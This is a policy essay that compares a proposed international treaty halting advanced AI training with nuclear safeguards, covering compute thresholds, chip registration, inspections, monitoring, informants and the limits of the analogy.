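Barnett describes what governments would need if they decided to stop the development of more capable AI. He bases his regime on a draft treaty he helped write, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), so the two works are not independent. He and his co-authors all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that AI far more capable than humans could lead to human extinction. The draft is useful even to readers who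 doubt this, because it sets exact limits and names precedents for them.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and accept its limits themselves. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which several models had already passed in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, who would check the code against a list of permitted techniques. Smaller runs would need no approval. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered and monitored data centre. People could keep using existing models.

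| Part of the regime | Closest nuclear measure | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip clusters | Accounts of nuclear material, and the Additional Protocol's list of sites | Close |
| Tracking of new chips from the factory onwards | The protocol's declarations of rotor workshops and exports | Close, though chips have many more buyers |
| Inspections of suspected sites | Short-notice visits under the protocol | Close in law, weaker in practice |
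| Constant monitoring of what chips compute | IAEA seals and cameras | Partial, since these watch material and equipment |
| Limit on training compute | Limits on Iran's enrichment under the 2015 deal | Partial, since those bound one country |
| Approval of the code and data for a training run | None | New |
| Ban on research that makes training cheaper | None in safeguards | New |

The protocol obliges states to declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle but does not forbid it. Scher and colleagues instead cite the American "born secret" rule of 1946, which classifies information about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produces it. That rule restricts disclosure within one country, and the US Supreme Court has never decided whether it is constitutional. A worldwide ban on a branch of computer science, checked by foreign inspectors, would go much further.

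Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement would bind the leading powers first, which would avoid the complaint that held up the Additional Protocol. But America and China could each veto its governing council's decisions, so it would be no better able than the IAEA to punish either of them.

### Declarations of chips and chip factories

Declarations help nuclear inspectors because centrifuge workshops make parts that have few other uses. Declarations also suit new AI chips well, because a handful of factories make nearly all of them and a government can record each chip before it is resold.

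Chips already in use are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that investigators could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced so far to the company that owns them. They could probably trace most of the rest too, which would leave about a million, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. If someone could gather all of those chips, and they were as fast as the ones in the earlier examples, they could carry out about 30 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

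Hiding 100,000 H100s in one place would be difficult. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Their own limit of 16 is far below what outsiders could detect, so enforcing it would depend on sales records, tip-offs and honest policing by each government.

AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, whereas uranium keeps indefinitely. If governments tracked every new chip, the gap in the records should shrink as untracked chips wore out or became obsolete. Barnett also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small customers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. Declarations are therefore the nuclear response that fits AI best, provided governments start before many more chips have spread.

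### Short-notice visits and constant monitoring

A surprise visit to a nuclear site works because the evidence is hard to remove in a day, but a data centre's operator can stop a forbidden program and delete the records within minutes. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any registered cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. They could count the chips but could not tell what those chips had computed the week before.

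Inspectors would therefore have to monitor data centres all the time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work without giving away company secrets. The owner would declare every large job. Inspectors would rerun small samples on computers that both sides trusted and check that the results matched. Power meters would give a rough total of the computing done, and the declared jobs would have to add up to it.

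This resembles the IAEA's accounting of nuclear material, and it would have the same problem with large facilities. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for three months, they perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A 5% error in the meters and calculations would create an uncertainty of about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than the draft treaty's limit for a whole training run. The 5% is only an illustration, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a mixture of old and new chips makes this kind of measurement difficult.

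Baker and colleagues also propose devices to record data passing between chips, and security features inside the chips. They warn that owners could probably get round the technical methods until researchers have done much more work on them. Until then, a government that wanted certainty might have to let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips were switched off, which Barnett describes as a last resort. Short-notice access can still help with suspected secret sites, but known data centres need permanent monitoring instead.

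Secret sites raise the question of how many visits inspectors would need. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers an evader who splits a training run among small groups of chips, each hidden behind the electricity meter of a larger business. If k of N possible sites hide chips and inspectors choose sites at random, the number of visits that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one is about

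3N / k.

With 50 hidden groups among 100,000 possible sites, that comes to about 6,000 visits, and with 500 groups, about 600. Splitting a run into more pieces makes each piece harder to notice but gives inspectors more chances to find one. A secret centrifuge plant, by contrast, is usually in one place.

The paper also states when a rational government would cheat. If p is the chance of being caught, L the penalty and G the gain from success, it cheats when

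pL < (1 − p)G.

A 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating when the gain equals the penalty, but the chance must be 90% when the gain is nine times the penalty. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance would consider the gain very large, so inspections alone might not deter it.

Power use would not reveal a small site. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so the 365 kilowatts that supply the new enrichment hall at Yongbyon could run about 500 of them, not counting the cooling. At the speed assumed above, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months.

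### Traces and witnesses

Uranium particles exposed Iran's false declaration in 2003, and nuclear tests leave traces too. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet bomb in 1949, but some senior American officials still refused to believe the result. The essay predicts that there will be no comparable evidence when somebody first builds a superintelligent AI.

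Sampling for traces is the one nuclear response that fails almost completely for AI. The nearest substitute may be to test the models themselves. Scher's list of 28 ways to check limits on research includes looking for gains in capability that a developer cannot explain. If a model performed much better than its declared training should allow, inspectors would have reason to ask questions. However, the gain might come from a better algorithm rather than a violation, and inspectors cannot test a model that its owner keeps hidden.

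Inspectors would have to rely on witnesses instead. American intelligence learned about Iran's centrifuges around 1991 by watching people. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees who could serve as witnesses. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send many employees to a building that the inspectors control, so that nobody could tell which of them had reported something.

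Using informants requires no new technology, but nobody knows how well informants would work against a government that chose loyal staff and told each of them very little. They will also become less useful if AI systems take over most of the research, because a secret project would then need fewer people.

### Measures aimed at motives

Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons decided not to, partly because the bomb has almost no use outside deterrence. A country that gave it up could still have electricity, hospitals and a modern army. Any government that gave up AI would lose far more, so an appeal to give up AI entirely would fail.

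Governments might still accept narrower limits in return for access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses one model for this, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers access in return for safeguards. The draft AI treaty would similarly let members buy chips and run existing models under supervision.

Such an offer depends on trust in the supplier, as fuel guarantees do. The American directive against Anthropic in June 2026 gave other governments a strong reason to want models of their own. AI suppliers could address the fear of being cut off more easily than uranium suppliers can, because a country that holds a copy of an approved model on its own chips does not have to fear that a foreign government will switch it off. But the copy would gradually become outdated unless the agreement also held back newer models elsewhere.

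A norm has to forbid a clearly defined act. Robichaud argues in Asterisk that the IAEA can do its job because people broadly agree on which nuclear activities are dangerous, and that no such agreement exists for AI. The taboo on nuclear weapons also grew out of the bombing of Hiroshima, and regional treaties then strengthened it. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined a 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from the region, which assured each of them that its neighbours were not building a bomb. AI companies or governments could similarly promise not to do something specific, such as release a model that can help a novice make a pathogen, if they could agree on a test for that ability.

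The great powers have to want the limit too. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. According to a study cited by Hatz, the Soviets feared it would preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible, according to the same study, only when both superpowers were vulnerable and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. A ban on superintelligence could have a similar basis if the American and Chinese governments each came to fear losing control of their own systems. That would be a stronger motive for restraint than any in the nuclear case, since a bomb does not act against its owner. But both governments would have to believe in the danger before anyone has seen it.

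Governments could also try to change what researchers want. From 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work, to give them less reason to sell their skills. A similar scheme for AI would have to compete with the very high salaries of perhaps tens of thousands of people. It might work after a ban had eliminated their old jobs, but would be unlikely to work before then.

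### Where the comparison fails

Stealing uranium leaves a gap in the accounts, but a thief can copy an AI model without removing the original. A government that gives up its bomb can hand over the material, and inspectors can check the amount against the plant's records. Barnett calls the verified deletion of a model an unsolved problem, partly because ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Responses that rely on recovering or destroying the product therefore fail for AI models. Controls on chips are not affected, because each chip is in only one place at a time.

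Physics sets the effort needed to separate uranium isotopes, whereas the compute needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling. By the draft treaty's figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes an unregistered cluster a poor way to cheat. But if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²² in about four years, and the same cluster could train it in a week. At the highest estimate, a factor of 60 a year, the compute needed would fall that far in little more than a year.

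Falling compute requirements weaken a compute limit from the start and eventually defeat it, unless governments keep lowering the limit or slow the research. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, to a tenth of its earlier pace, the hundredfold drop in compute would take about 42 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one. Those figures are probably too hopeful, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas and AI systems might do much of their work. Still, they show why the rest of the regime depends on restricting research, the part with the least precedent.

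A first nuclear weapon changes a country's position at once, while AI becomes more useful gradually. The IAEA can therefore plan its inspections around a fixed amount of uranium-235. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they chose 10²⁴ FLOP as a cautious guess. A limit can still be useful, but it needs to be adjustable. In an emergency, their draft agreement would let the head of its technical body change the threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the governing council would have to agree. The drawback is that members would argue over the number repeatedly, and a country that was behind would suspect that the leading countries had chosen it to stay ahead.

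Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear bombs. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. In some ways this makes inspection easier, since companies have to obey the law and keep financial records. It also makes restraint harder, because a halt to AI development would affect investments throughout the economy, and Barnett expects the companies to lobby against one. The value of civilian AI weakens any broad ban and rules out general abstention. It mainly changes how inspections must be designed, because companies will not admit foreign inspectors who could steal their code.

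Running a model takes far less equipment than training it. By Barnett's figures, a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A cybersecurity director quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) put the minimum at eight to 16 chips for standard designs, and at 72 or more for designs that divide the work among specialised parts. A cluster of 16 would not have to be registered under the draft treaty. Once a dangerous model is public, governments therefore cannot control its use by counting chips, except at very large scale. Control there is weaker but still possible, because running thousands of copies takes a data centre. Barnett concludes that governments would have to prevent such a model from being trained in the first place, and he is right about models whose weights are public.

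There is also much less time to build controls for AI than there was for nuclear technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has serious gaps. Open-weight models are only months behind the best ones. The draft treaty allows 120 days just to compile the first register of chips, and Scher and colleagues expect developing secure monitoring features inside chips to take another two to five years.

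Robichaud is encouraged that nuclear rules started weak and became stronger after each crisis. Governments could learn this way because nuclear technology moved slowly. AI's faster pace doesn't by itself rule out any of the chip controls, but it does mean that governments can't wait for a crisis to design them, because a model released during the crisis would stay available. Governments that want the option of limiting AI training would have to register chips and test monitoring equipment before deciding whether to impose limits.
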